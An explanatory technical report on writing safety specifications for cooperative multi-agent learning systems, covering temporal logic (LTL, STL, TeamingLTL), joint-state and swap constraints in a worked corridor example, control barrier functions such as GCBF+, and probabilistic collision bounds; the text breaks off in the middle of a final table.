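# Writing safety specifications for cooperative multi-agent systems: temporal logic, joint-state constraints and their limits

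## What is a safety specification for a team of learning agents?

A safety specification for a team of learning agents states, in a language that a computer can check, what the agents must never do together. The agents may be simulated learners, robots or programs built on language models. They learn by trial and error, so nobody writes their behaviour in advance, and an engineer uses the specification to set limits that the learned behaviour must respect. Most specifications use temporal logic, a family of logics for describing how things change over time, which computer scientists began applying to programs in the 1970s.

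Two robots in a warehouse corridor can illustrate the basic concepts. The corridor is a row of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, and is too narrow for the robots to pass each other. Robot A starts in cell 1 and robot B in cell 6. Each carries a parcel that must go down a chute in cell 3. At every step, each robot moves one cell left or right, or waits. A parcel drops as soon as its robot reaches the chute. The designer wants the robots to deliver both parcels quickly and never crash.

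### The corridor as a Markov game

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The definition here follows *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). A Markov game has a set of agents, here A and B, and a set of joint states. A joint state is the state of every agent and of their shared environment at one moment. In the corridor, it consists of the two agents' positions and a record of which parcels have gone down the chute, so there are at most 6 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 144 joint states. Each agent has its own set of actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states (A cannot move left from cell 1). A joint action consists of one action from each agent, so with three moves each, A and B have nine joint actions. The number grows quickly as agents are added.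 With ten actions per agent, N agents have 10^N joint actions (*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, 2026).

Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that joint action a in joint state s leads to joint state s′. They are all 0 or 1 in a deterministic simulator, but some are between 0 and 1 for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. They depend on the whole joint action. For example, if A is in cell 2, B is in cell 4, and A moves right, whether A delivers a parcel or hits B depends on what B does in the same step.

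The game is cooperative when the agents work for a common reward. *A Modular Perspective* takes this strictly: every agent receives the same number. Adalat and colleagues let each agent keep its own reward function R_i and judge the team by the expected discounted sum,

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes an early delivery worth more than a late one. If every agent trains on that sum, the two definitions come to the same thing.

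The π in the formula is the joint policy. A policy gives one agent a probability for each of its actions in each state, and a joint policy is one policy per agent. Agents that act separately choose independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. If A is again in cell 2 and B in cell 4, and each enters the chute cell with probability one half, they collide one time in four. If they enter with probabilities p and q, the chance of a collision is pq, which is zero only if one of the robots is certain to hold back. The robots have no shared random signal to decide who goes first, so to rule out a collision in that joint state, the same robot must give way every time.

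### Teammates that keep changing

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that bring reward, was originally developed for a single learner. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman observed that the underlying theory assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules stay fixed, and so cannot account for a second agent that adapts. He used Markov games to include such an agent, but worked out only the case of two players with opposite goals and acknowledged that this left out cooperation.

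The corridor shows what goes wrong. When A moves right from cell 2 with B in cell 4, A crashes with exactly the probability that B gives to moving left. Early in training B picks among its three moves at random, and the figure is 1/3. If B then learns to wait, it falls towards 0, and if B learns to hurry, it climbs towards 1. The corridor itself is the same throughout. In symbols, A faces the transition probabilities

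P_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ_{a_B} π_B(a_B | s) · P(s′ | s, a_A, a_B),

and every update to B's policy π_B changes them. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the general point the same way: a change in a teammate's policy can make an agent's effective dynamics non-stationary though the environment stays as it was. Meanwhile B is adapting to A, so each robot is aiming at a target that moves because the other is aiming too. Littman warned that training two ordinary single-agent learners together has no mathematical justification, and that in practice both may stop learning too early, though he also found that it sometimes works well.

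Subtracting reward for every crash helps, but it teaches agent A how dangerous a move was given how agent B behaved at the time. With a shared reward, it is also hard to tell which agent's actions earned it. *A Modular Perspective* gives an example in which one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another. The team reward is positive, so the first agent learns to walk away. Adalat and colleagues add that reward penalties cannot be used to verify that a policy is safe once deployed. These problems motivate interest in a separate written requirement and in shields, which are components computed from that requirement that block or replace dangerous actions.

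### From joint states to traces

A formula needs basic statements to work with. These are the atomic propositions, each true or false in any given joint state. Five will do for the corridor:

- collide: both robots are in the same cell
- atA, atB: robot A (or B) is in the chute cell
- doneA, doneB: robot A (or B) has delivered its parcel

The labelling function is the rule that decides which propositions hold in which joint state. Applied to each joint state of a run in turn, it produces a trace, the sequence of labelled joint states. Here is a run in which the robots take turns at the chute:

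| Step | A's cell | B's cell | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | { } |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | { } |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | {atA, doneA} |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | {atB, doneA, doneB} |

If both robots wait from then on, the last label repeats forever. The standard definition makes traces infinite, which suits systems with no natural end. Training usually runs in episodes that end, so many researchers use a version of temporal logic for finite traces.

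A computer checks a formula using only the right-hand column. That column omits anything the propositions don't describe, such as speed or the exact cell of a robot away from the chute.

Authors also differ on where labels come from. Adalat and colleagues label the joint state as a whole, so a proposition like collide is available directly. In *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026), each agent has its own propositions, which no other agent shares, and the team's label is the union of the individual ones. Because collide depends on two robots' positions, no single robot's label can contain it. Whoever writes the specification has to write it out as "A is in cell 1 and B is in cell 1, or A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 2", and so on. In *SpecMAGIC* (2026), a method for training teams on many tasks, each agent works out its own propositions from its local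 observation.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about a trace. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed it, or at least its core, for checking computer programs. He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which are supposed to run indefinitely and so can't be judged by a final output. He reduced most of what people want from a program to invariance, meaning that something holds throughout, and eventuality, meaning that something is bound to follow. One of his invariants was mutual exclusion, under which two programs must never both be in their critical sections, the stretches of code that only one of them may run at a time. The rule against collisions is the same invariant with a cell in place of the critical section.

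Vardi's history of the subject, *From Church and Prior to PSL* (2008), calls Pnueli's paper the "big bang" of temporal logic for programs. Pnueli remarked in passing that his framework also covered programs that drive robots, and roboticists later adopted temporal logic for motion planning, followed by reinforcement learning researchers. In *SpecMAGIC*, the reward comes from the LTL task that the designers give the team, so they don't write a reward function.

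Pnueli's 1977 system had only "always" and "eventually". Vardi presents the version now in general use, which takes "next" and "until" as basic and defines "always" and "eventually" from "until". In the table, ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The last label of each trace repeats forever.

| Operator | Holds at a step when | Example | Short trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| always, G φ | φ holds at that step and at every later one | G ¬collide: the robots are never in the same cell. | { }, { }, {atA, doneA}, {doneA, collide} breaks it. |
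| eventually, F φ | φ holds at that step or at some later one | F doneB: robot B delivers sooner or later. | { }, { }, { }, {atB, doneB} satisfies it. |
| next, X φ | φ holds one step later | G(atA → X ¬atA): whenever A is at the chute, it is gone one step later. | { }, { }, {atA, doneA}, {atA, doneA} breaks it. |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ holds then or later, and φ holds at every step before that | (¬atB) U doneA: B keeps off the chute until A has delivered. | { }, { }, {atA, doneA}, {atB, doneA, doneB} satisfies it. |

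A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. Bracket placement changes what a formula requires. The formula F atA ∧ F atB, where ∧ means "and", requires each robot to reach the chute at some time, whereas F(atA ∧ atB) requires both to be there at the same time, which means a crash in a one-lane corridor.

A formula is true or false of a single trace, but a joint policy with any randomness in it can produce many traces. Adalat and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a joint policy satisfies a safety formula only if every run it can produce does. The same three researchers use a more lenient definition in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), which attaches a probability to each formula, so that a requirement has the form "this holds with probability at least q". Robots that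 crash in one episode out of a thousand fail G ¬collide under the strict definition but pass at q = 0.99. Over a thousand independent episodes, they have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash.

### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

A finite opening stretch of a trace is a bad prefix if every trace that begins with it violates the formula. A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. "Never collide", written G ¬collide, is a safety property. If a trace violates it, there is a first step at which collide is true, and the trace up to and including that step is a bad prefix because nothing the robots do afterwards can undo the collision. In the table above, the bad prefix is { }, { }, {atA, doneA}, {doneA, collide}.

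By contrast, "both robots eventually deliver", F doneA ∧ F doneB, is a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen and no finite run can refute it. Any finite run, even a million steps in which neither robot delivers, can be followed by steps in which A delivers and then B does. The whole trace then satisfies the formula, so no finite run is a bad prefix. This argument considers all possible sequences of labels, including those that a given pair of robots could never produce. If B's battery is dead, an engineer can see that B will not deliver, but the trace so far is still not a bad prefix.

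Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Both parcels are down the chute by step 20" is a safety property because a trace that reaches step 20 with a parcel undelivered has failed for good. Finite episodes have a similar effect, because a parcel still undelivered when the episode ends counts as a failure.

Some formulas combine safety and liveness. (¬atB) U doneA forbids B to reach the chute before A has delivered, which is safety, and also requires A to deliver eventually, which is liveness. Every requirement on traces can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. To keep only the safety part, logicians use "weak until", φ W ψ, which also holds if ψ never does, as long as φ holds forever. Adalat and colleagues' shielding paper uses only formulas built from next and weak until, with negation allowed only on atomic propositions, and every formula of that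 form is a safety property. Such formulas can't require the robots to deliver parcels. Robots that wait forever at their own ends of the corridor satisfy G ¬collide, so the incentive to deliver has to come from the reward.

### Intention, formula and behaviour

What the designer intends, what the formula requires under its labelling, and what the trained agents do can all differ from one another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and found weak points throughout the process of turning a human requirement into an enforced one. A specification may get the meaning of the requirement wrong. A verifier may check the plan against an inaccurate model of the world, and an enforcement mechanism may block single unsafe actions yet leave the task as a whole unsafe. Robots can fail in the same ways. A mistake in specification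 makes the formula differ from the designer's intention, and the other failures let the agents' behaviour violate the formula or the intention behind it.

The corridor example already contains a mismatch between intention and formula, which this report calls the specification gap. Suppose the simulator moves both robots at once and does not check whether they have swapped places. At step 2 of the run above, A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 4. At step 3, B moves left to cell 3, while A could either back away to cell 2, as in the table, or move right to cell 4. In a real corridor, the second choice would cause a head-on crash. In the simulator, the robots are never in the same cell, A's parcel still drops at step 2 and B's at step 3, and the reward is identical, so training does not favor the harmless move.

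Making collide true for neighbouring cells as well would not fix this, because the harmless run would then break the formula at step 2, when the robots are only side by side. A more elaborate LTL formula over the five propositions would not help either, because the crash and the orderly handover produce the same trace, so any formula that accepts one accepts the other. The designer would have to add a proposition whose value differs between the two runs.

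## How is a constraint on the joint state written down?

To tell the head-on crash from the orderly handover, the formula needs the robots' positions. Let a1 to a6 mean that robot A is in cell 1 to 6, and let b1 to b6 mean the same for robot B. The ban on sharing a cell then reads

G ¬[(a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a2 ∧ b2) ∨ … ∨ (a6 ∧ b6)],

where ∨ means "or". If the robots swap places, the trace contains {a3, b4} followed by {a4, b3}. If A backs away and B moves up, it contains {a3, b4} followed by {a2, b3}. The traces now differ, but the formula accepts both, since no label in either puts the robots in the same cell. Each joint state in the crash is harmless on its own. The crash happens in the step between them.

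The next operator can describe that step:

G[(a3 ∧ b4) → ¬X(a4 ∧ b3)].

If A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 4, they must not be in cells 4 and 3 respectively one step later. This clause rejects the swap and accepts the handover. The corridor has five pairs of neighbouring cells, and the robots could swap in either direction, so banning every swap takes ten clauses. Five of them cover cases where A is to the right of B. These cases cannot happen if A starts on the left and the other clauses hold, but including them keeps the specification correct for other starting positions.

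Some joint constraints apply to transitions, so a list of forbidden joint states cannot express them. The swap ban is still a safety property, because any violation has a bad prefix that ends at the step where the robots have changed places. A designer who prefers constraints on single states can store each robot's previous cell in the joint state and have the labelling function mark swaps. The formula then shortens to G ¬swap, but the number of joint states may grow from 144 to 144 × 36 = 5,184.

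The position of the negation matters at the end of an episode. In the usual logic for finite traces, X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step, so the clause above holds there automatically. If the designer wrote X ¬(a4 ∧ b3) instead, an episode that ended with the robots in cells 3 and 4 would count as a violation even though nothing had gone wrong.

### Conflict types in path finding

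Researchers in multi-agent path finding, who plan routes for many robots on a map of cells, have named these faults, and *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) lists the common ones. In the table, c_A(t) is the cell robot A occupies at step t.

| Conflict | What happens | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| same cell (vertex) | Two robots occupy one cell at the same step. | c_A(t) = c_B(t) |
| swap | Two robots exchange cells in one step. | c_A(t+1) = c_B(t) and c_B(t+1) = c_A(t) |
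| following | A robot enters a cell that another occupied one step before. | c_B(t+1) = c_A(t) |
| cycle | Several robots in a ring each move into the next one's cell in the same step. | following, all the way round the ring |

The list also has an "edge conflict", in which two robots travel between the same two cells in the same direction at once. A ban on sharing a cell already excludes this. However, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that recent papers often use "edge conflict" to mean a swap. Anyone who reads "no edge conflicts" in a requirement should check which meaning its author intended.

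A ban on following also rules out swaps and cycles, because in both, each robot follows another. It doesn't rule out two robots sharing a cell. If A enters cell 3 from cell 2 while B enters it from cell 4, neither has followed the other.

Whether to ban following depends on the machines. The orderly handover contains a following conflict because B enters cell 3 in the same step that A leaves it. This is harmless in a simulator that moves both robots at once, but with real robots, B's front may arrive before A's back has cleared the cell. A ban on following would make B wait one more step, and the second parcel would drop at step 4 instead of step 3. Cycles of three or more robots cannot occur in a single row of cells, but four robots on a two-by-two block can rotate. If each waits for the cell ahead to clear, none of them can ever move, so the 2025 paper on deadlocks treats a cycle as meeting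 the condition for deadlock.

### How the formula grows

Every pair of robots needs its own clauses. Two robots in the corridor need 6 same-cell clauses and 10 swap clauses. Four robots form 6 pairs, so they need 6 × 6 = 36 same-cell clauses and 6 × 10 = 60 swap clauses. Replacing the swap clauses with a ban on following would take 12 clauses per pair, or 72 for four robots. Larger groups need no clauses of their own, because three robots in one cell violate the same-cell clause for each pair among them.

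N robots form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred robots on a floor of 25 by 40 cells form 4,950 pairs and need nearly 5 million same-cell clauses and about 19 million swap clauses. The number of clauses grows only with the square of the number of robots, while the number of possible combinations of positions grows exponentially, from 36 for two robots in the corridor to 1,296 for four.

Nobody types such formulas out in full. *Routing and Scheduling in Answer Set Programming applied to Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024), which uses a style of logic programming, states each condition once with variables, and a program expands them. In the notation of the table, its same-cell condition is c_a(i) ≠ c_b(i) for all distinct robots a and b and every step i, and its condition on following is c_a(i+1) ≠ c_b(i). The designer can also let the simulator compute propositions such as collide and swap, which leaves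 a formula of two short clauses. The checking code then becomes part of the specification, so a bug in that code changes the requirement even though the formula stays the same.

### Distances, durations and robustness

Real robots move continuously, and an engineer is more likely to ask that they keep half a metre apart than that they stay out of each other's cells. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles requirements of this kind. It is a temporal logic over real-valued signals, such as positions and speeds. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators carry time intervals. If d(t) is the distance in metres between two robots at time t, "keep 0.5 m apart for 60 seconds" becomes

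G_[0,60] (d(t) ≥ 0.5).

An STL formula also has a robustness value, a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Guided by Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out the usual rules. The robustness of an inequality is the margin by which it holds, here d(t) − 0.5. Negation flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. For the distance requirement, this gives

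ρ = min over t in [0, 60] of (d(t) − 0.5).

Suppose a sensor reads the distance every ten seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Margin (m) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The robustness is 0.2 m, so the true distances at the sampled times would still satisfy the formula even if every reading were up to 0.2 m too high. If the reading at 30 seconds were 0.4 m, the robustness would be −0.1 m. Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so robots that come 0.1 m too close for an instant get the same value as robots that stay 0.1 m too close for the whole minute.

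A constraint that holds at every reading can also be violated between readings, as in the corridor swap. Suppose two robots drive past each other in opposite directions on parallel lines 0.3 m apart, each at 1 m/s. At one reading they are 1 m short of being level, and at the next, one second later, they are 1 m past it. They are √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04 m apart at both readings, so the sampled robustness is 0.54 m. Halfway between the readings they were 0.3 m apart, so the true robustness is −0.2 m.

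With a speed limit, a requirement checked only at each reading can also guarantee a minimum distance between readings. If two robots can never approach each other faster than V, and the readings are Δ seconds apart, the distance can fall at most VΔ/2 below the average of two successive readings. Requiring a distance of at least 0.5 + VΔ/2 metres at every reading therefore keeps the robots at least 0.5 m apart throughout. With V = 2 m/s, the required distance is 1.5 m for readings a second apart and 0.53 m for readings every 0.03 seconds.

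### Learning from a robustness value

A learning algorithm can use robustness as a reward because it measures how well a team is doing, which a true-or-false verdict does not. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained simulated vehicles this way. In their main test, broken-down cars block three lanes of a road and three autonomous vehicles must pass through the one open lane. Each vehicle has an STL formula for keeping its distance and others for reaching its destination, stopping before the narrow stretch and not waiting there too long. Its reward is a weighted sum of the robustness values over a recent stretch of driving. This differs from the rule for "and", under which only the lowest value would count. A shield also enforces the distance requirement.

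The method was compared with two standard multi-agent learning algorithms, MAPPO and MAA2C, trained on a conventional hand-designed reward. The figures are the share of episodes without a collision.

| Method | 3 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| STL reward with shield | 97% | 90% |
| MAPPO | 74% | 64% |
| MAA2C | 88% | 68% |
| MAPPO without shield | 65% | 20% |

The study lists MAPPO without the shield separately, so plain MAPPO presumably had it. In that case, the shield helped most in the larger team, where it raised the share of collision-free episodes from 20 to 64 per cent. The STL reward added another 26 points, but one episode in ten still ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues prove that their shield keeps the system safe, but the proof assumes a valid safety condition and a simplified model of how the vehicles move.

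In a second set of tests, agents had to visit one group of landmarks and then another. The STL-trained agents got a mean return of −162, against −169 for the baseline, a difference much smaller than the spread in either result. The study also scored both methods by the STL reward, which only one of them had trained on. The stated requirements include visiting the first group before the second, but the formulas only require agents to cover the first group at some time and eventually settle on the second. Agents that went to the second group, then the first, then back to the second would satisfy them. An "until" clause, "not at the second group until the first is done", would have enforced the order.

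### Control barrier functions

Robustness grades a stretch of motion. A controller has to decide what a robot may do at this instant, and for that engineers often use a control barrier function, a function h of the joint state that is at least zero when the state is safe. For two robots at positions p_A and p_B with a minimum distance d_min, the usual choice is squared distance minus squared minimum distance:

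h = ‖p_A − p_B‖² − d_min².

The controller must then keep the rate of change of h, written ḣ, within a limit:

ḣ ≥ −αh, with α > 0.

When the robots are far apart, h is large and may fall quickly. As they come closer, the permitted rate shrinks, reaching zero at the minimum distance. If h always falls at the maximum permitted rate, it decays as h(0)·e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. Meeting this condition at each moment therefore ensures "always keep your distance", provided that some permitted action can meet it in every state.

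The condition still couples the robots, because ḣ depends on both velocities. Written out, it is

2(p_A − p_B)·(v_A − v_B) ≥ −αh.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, describe the standard way to separate it, which gives each robot half of the allowance:

- for A: 2(p_A − p_B)·v_A ≥ −αh/2
- for B: −2(p_A − p_B)·v_B ≥ −αh/2

Adding the two lines gives back the joint condition. Each line contains only one robot's velocity, so A needs to know B's position but not the velocity B will choose.

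Suppose two robots, A and B, are 1 m apart and heading straight for each other, with a minimum distance of 0.5 m and α = 1 per second. Then h = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If A approaches at speed u, the left side of its condition is −2 × 1 × u, so 2u ≤ 0.375 and u ≤ 0.1875 m/s. The same limit holds for B. The limit for each robot is about 0.47 m/s at a distance of 2 m, about 0.05 m/s at 0.6 m, and zero at 0.5 m.

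Splitting the condition in half is stricter than the joint condition requires. If B stands still, A could safely approach at 0.375 m/s, but A's own constraint still limits it to 0.1875 m/s. The split also relies on B keeping to its half. Nobody controls an obstacle, so a robot avoiding one has to meet the whole condition by itself. The shares do not have to be equal. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) allows each pair of robots any two shares that add up to 1. In the example, shares of two thirds and one third would allow speeds of 0.25 and 0.125 m/s.

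*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) enforces such conditions by replacing the robots' planned controls with the nearest ones, in the least-squares sense, that satisfy every pairwise condition. A robot that plans to approach at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away slows to its limit, while one that plans to drive away keeps its planned control.

If a controller sets a robot's acceleration rather than its velocity, ḣ doesn't depend on the control, and a fast robot may be unable to stop in time. For this case, Zhang and colleagues' hand-written controllers use ḣ + α₀h as the barrier function, where α₀ is a second constant, so that the constraint accounts for closing speed as well as distance.

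In a larger team, the conditions can also conflict. Suppose robot C is between A on its left and B on its right, and both are closing in. To stay safe, C and A must accelerate apart by at least 2 m/s² in total, and so must C and B. Under an equal split, C must accelerate at 1 m/s² or more to the right, away from A, and at 1 m/s² or more to the left, away from B. C can satisfy either condition but not both, even with a stronger motor. If A and B each accelerate away from C at 2 m/s² instead, C doesn't need to accelerate at all.

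In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) give an exact test for such conflicts. For every weighting of the conditions, they subtract what the conditions require from the most that the robots' actuators can contribute. The smallest result is the reserve, and suitable controls exist exactly when it is not negative. If each robot above can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the team's reserve is 1 m/s², whereas C's reserve under the equal split is −1 m/s² however strong its motor is. They choose the shares that make the smallest reserve of any robot as large as possible. In their simulations, this reduced the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. The test covers one instant, so a team that passes it now may still reach a conflict later.

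### Learned barrier functions for large teams

For drones or car-like robots with limited acceleration, a valid h is hard to find by hand. The GCBF+ method of Zhang and colleagues learns one with a neural network. The network treats the team as a graph that links each robot to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range, and it computes h for each robot from those neighbours alone. Training labels a situation safe if the current policy avoids collisions for a set number of further steps, 32 in most of the experiments. It pushes h above zero in safe situations and below zero in collisions, and penalises any breach of the condition on ḣ. A second network learns each robot's controls by imitating a central solver that satisfies the conditions, so the robots need no solver once deployed.

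Zhang and colleagues prove that if a function of this kind meets its condition everywhere, it certifies teams of any size. They trained on 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024, while the central solvers they used for comparison could not handle more than 32. However, the proof doesn't cover the trained network, because nobody can feasibly check that the network meets the condition in every state.

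Changing the constant α between 0.1 and 10 made little difference, but fewer agents reached their goals at 0.01 and more of them collided at 100. One of the hand-written controllers in the comparison had a few collisions despite its safety proof. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the proof assumes continuous control, while the simulator updates at intervals.

Later work addresses several of these weaknesses. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) replaces the condition on h's rate of change with a requirement that h at each step be at least 1 − a times its value at the previous step. With a = 1.2, h could fall below zero in a single step, and the learned policy was unsafe. The method doesn't need to know the robots' dynamics in advance, but it was tested with at most seven agents. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control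 with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) instead reformulates the constrained learning problem to make training more stable, and reports the best overall performance on eight tasks in two simulators.

GCBF+ agents also deadlock by blocking one another, especially in crowded spaces. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, attribute this to controllers that look only one step ahead. Their method learns both h and the long-run cost of reaching the goal, and adapts the balance between safety and progress to each robot's current neighbours. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which runs GCBF+ beneath a planner for STL requirements, leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because of these deadlocks.

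GCBF+ assumes that all robots move alike. In *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) add a description of the velocities each robot can reach from its current state in the next moment. They do this because a robot that can sidestep and one that steers like a car have different ways out of the same situation. They trained their method on eight robots of four types. When they left car-like robots out of training but included them in the tests, the method kept more of them safe than versions given only each robot's type.

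| Source | Team sizes | Agents that never collided |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | trained on 8, tested on up to 1,024 | over 80% with more than 1,000 agents |
| *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization* | 3, 5 and 7 | close to 100% with 3, "high" with 5 and 7 |
| Wang, Shu and colleagues | trained on 8, tested on 256 and 1,024 | more than with GCBF+ in the same tests |
| Kim and colleagues | trained on 8, tested on 16 to 128 | 100% with 16 and 32, 98.9% with 128 |

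Crowding matters at least as much as team size, so the rows are not a ranking. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, over 98 per cent of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision despite 128 obstacles, but they had sixteen times the floor area of the most crowded version. Kim and colleagues' figure for 32 robots falls from 100 to 95.3 per cent when they add 32 obstacles.

These percentages count agents, whereas the traffic study counted episodes. If 80 per cent of a thousand agents stay safe, two hundred have collided, and the share of episodes without a collision is probably zero. Even at 98.9 per cent, an average of 1.4 of the 128 robots broke the distance rule in each run. These teams fail the strict definition, which requires every possible run to satisfy the formula. A team may also have a high safety rate because its robots merely wait. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement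 Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026), a barrier-based safety layer prevented every collision, but the success rate fell from 88 to 68 per cent as the team grew.

### Limits on the probability of a collision

Sometimes no controller can satisfy an absolute ban. If a robot's position sensor has an error with no upper bound, as in the common bell-curve model, every distance leaves some chance of a collision. The designer can then demand that the probability of a collision within T steps be at most p, which is often written

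P≤p [F≤T collide].

*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) applies the idea to barrier functions. It requires the safety condition for each pair of robots to hold with a chosen probability and gives each robot a share of that requirement, much as in the case without uncertainty. If a robot finds no control that meets its share, it brakes to a halt.

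Both numbers in the requirement matter, because small risks build up over steps just as they do over episodes. To keep the chance of a collision below 1 per cent over 1,000 independent steps, the team has to bring the chance per step down to about one in 100,000. A bound means little without a time horizon, and a bound on each step is much weaker than the same bound on the whole run.

Limits on collision probability are also harder to extend from pairs of robots to a whole team than outright bans are. If no pair ever collides, the team never collides, however many pairs there are. But if each pair collides with probability at most p, the team's risk may be as high as p times the number of pairs. A team of 128 robots has 8,128 pairs, so to guarantee a team risk of at most 1 per cent by this reasoning, the designer has to keep each pair's risk to about one in a million.

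Limiting an average is weaker still. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization* considers requiring the barrier condition to hold on average over the states the team visits, but rejects this as insufficient for safety because a wide margin in one state can cancel a violation in another. To prevent this, its training objective counts only the violations.

In testing, a single collision shows that a team violates an absolute ban, but no single run can show that it violates a probabilistic requirement, because a team that meets the requirement may still be unlucky. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per run is below 1 per cent, an engineer needs 299 independent runs without a collision. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such runs. The policy must also stay fixed throughout, so this method does not work for agents that are still learning. *Safety-Contract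 Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), a study of agents that defend computer networks, accordingly presents its violation rate as a measured outcome, not a formal guarantee on the probability.

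## How does a specification say whether one agent, every agent or the group is responsible?

The sentence "Every agent can prevent a breach" is ambiguous, and Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, use it to show why requirements for teams are hard to formalise. It may mean that each agent can prevent some breach, possibly a different one for each agent. It may also mean that there is one particular breach that every agent can prevent. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the two meanings are:

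- some breach for each agent: ∀x [Agent(x) → ∃y (Breach(y) ∧ CanPrevent(x, y))]
- one breach for all agents: ∃y [Breach(y) ∧ ∀x (Agent(x) → CanPrevent(x, y))]

Suppose robots A and B guard a warehouse with a north door and a south door. If A can shut only the north door and B only the south door, each robot can prevent a breach, but there is no breach that both can prevent. If A breaks down, the north door stays open. If both robots can shut the north door, either can shut it when the other breaks down.

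Now suppose each door is so heavy that two robots must shut it together. Both formulas are then false, although the team can still prevent a breach. English often uses the same words for two kinds of claim, which Aruta and colleagues call "distributive" (about each agent separately) and "collective" (about the agents acting as a coalition).

### Formulas that do not name the agents

Most propositions in the LTL formulas for the corridor name a robot, as in atA and doneB. This makes clear who has to do what, but the designer must rewrite the formulas whenever the team changes. *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic* (Fawcett and Konidaris, 2026) extends LTL so that formulas never refer to a particular agent. In this logic, TeamingLTL, the proposition "at" is true if at least one agent in the group is at the chute, so its negation, ¬at, means that no agent in the group is there.

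Dropping the robots' names from a formula can change the rule it expresses. For example, G(atA → X ¬atA) requires robot A to leave the chute after one step. Without the name, the formula becomes G(at → X ¬at), which requires the chute to be empty one step after any robot has been there. If A delivers at step 2, B delivers at step 3 and B backs away at step 4, each robot has left after one step. The run still violates the unnamed formula, because B is at the chute one step after A was.

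The designer needs one of TeamingLTL's extra operators to require each robot to obey the rule individually. Fawcett and Konidaris write A for "a single agent" and E for "every agent". The table spells the two operators out because other temporal logics use A for "all" and E for "exists", and one of the robots here is also called A.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| one(φ) | At least one agent satisfies the whole of φ by itself. |
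| every(φ) | Each agent in the group satisfies φ by itself. |
| [ψ] | A group with at least one member satisfies ψ, and its members belong to no other group at the same level. |
| {ψ} | An optional group satisfies ψ if it has any members. |
| c ψ | c separate groups each satisfy ψ. |

The rule for individual robots is every(G(at → X ¬at)), which accepts the run above. The order of "every" and F matters here too, since every(F at) requires each robot to reach the chute at some time, whereas F every(at) requires all of them to be there at once.

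A group can contain smaller groups drawn from its members. An optional group suits work that the team should do only if it has robots to spare. An optional group is a poor way to write a safety duty, because the team satisfies the formula even if the group is empty.

Fawcett and Konidaris illustrate the single-agent operator with a robot that holds a can and pushes a box. Let h mean "holding a can" and p mean "pushing a box". In a team of two robots, one(h ∧ p) stands for

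(h_A ∧ p_A) ∨ (h_B ∧ p_B),

while h ∧ p stands for

(h_A ∨ h_B) ∧ (p_A ∨ p_B).

| What the robots are doing | one(h ∧ p) | h ∧ p | [h] ∧ [p] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds a can and pushes a box, B is idle | true | true | false |
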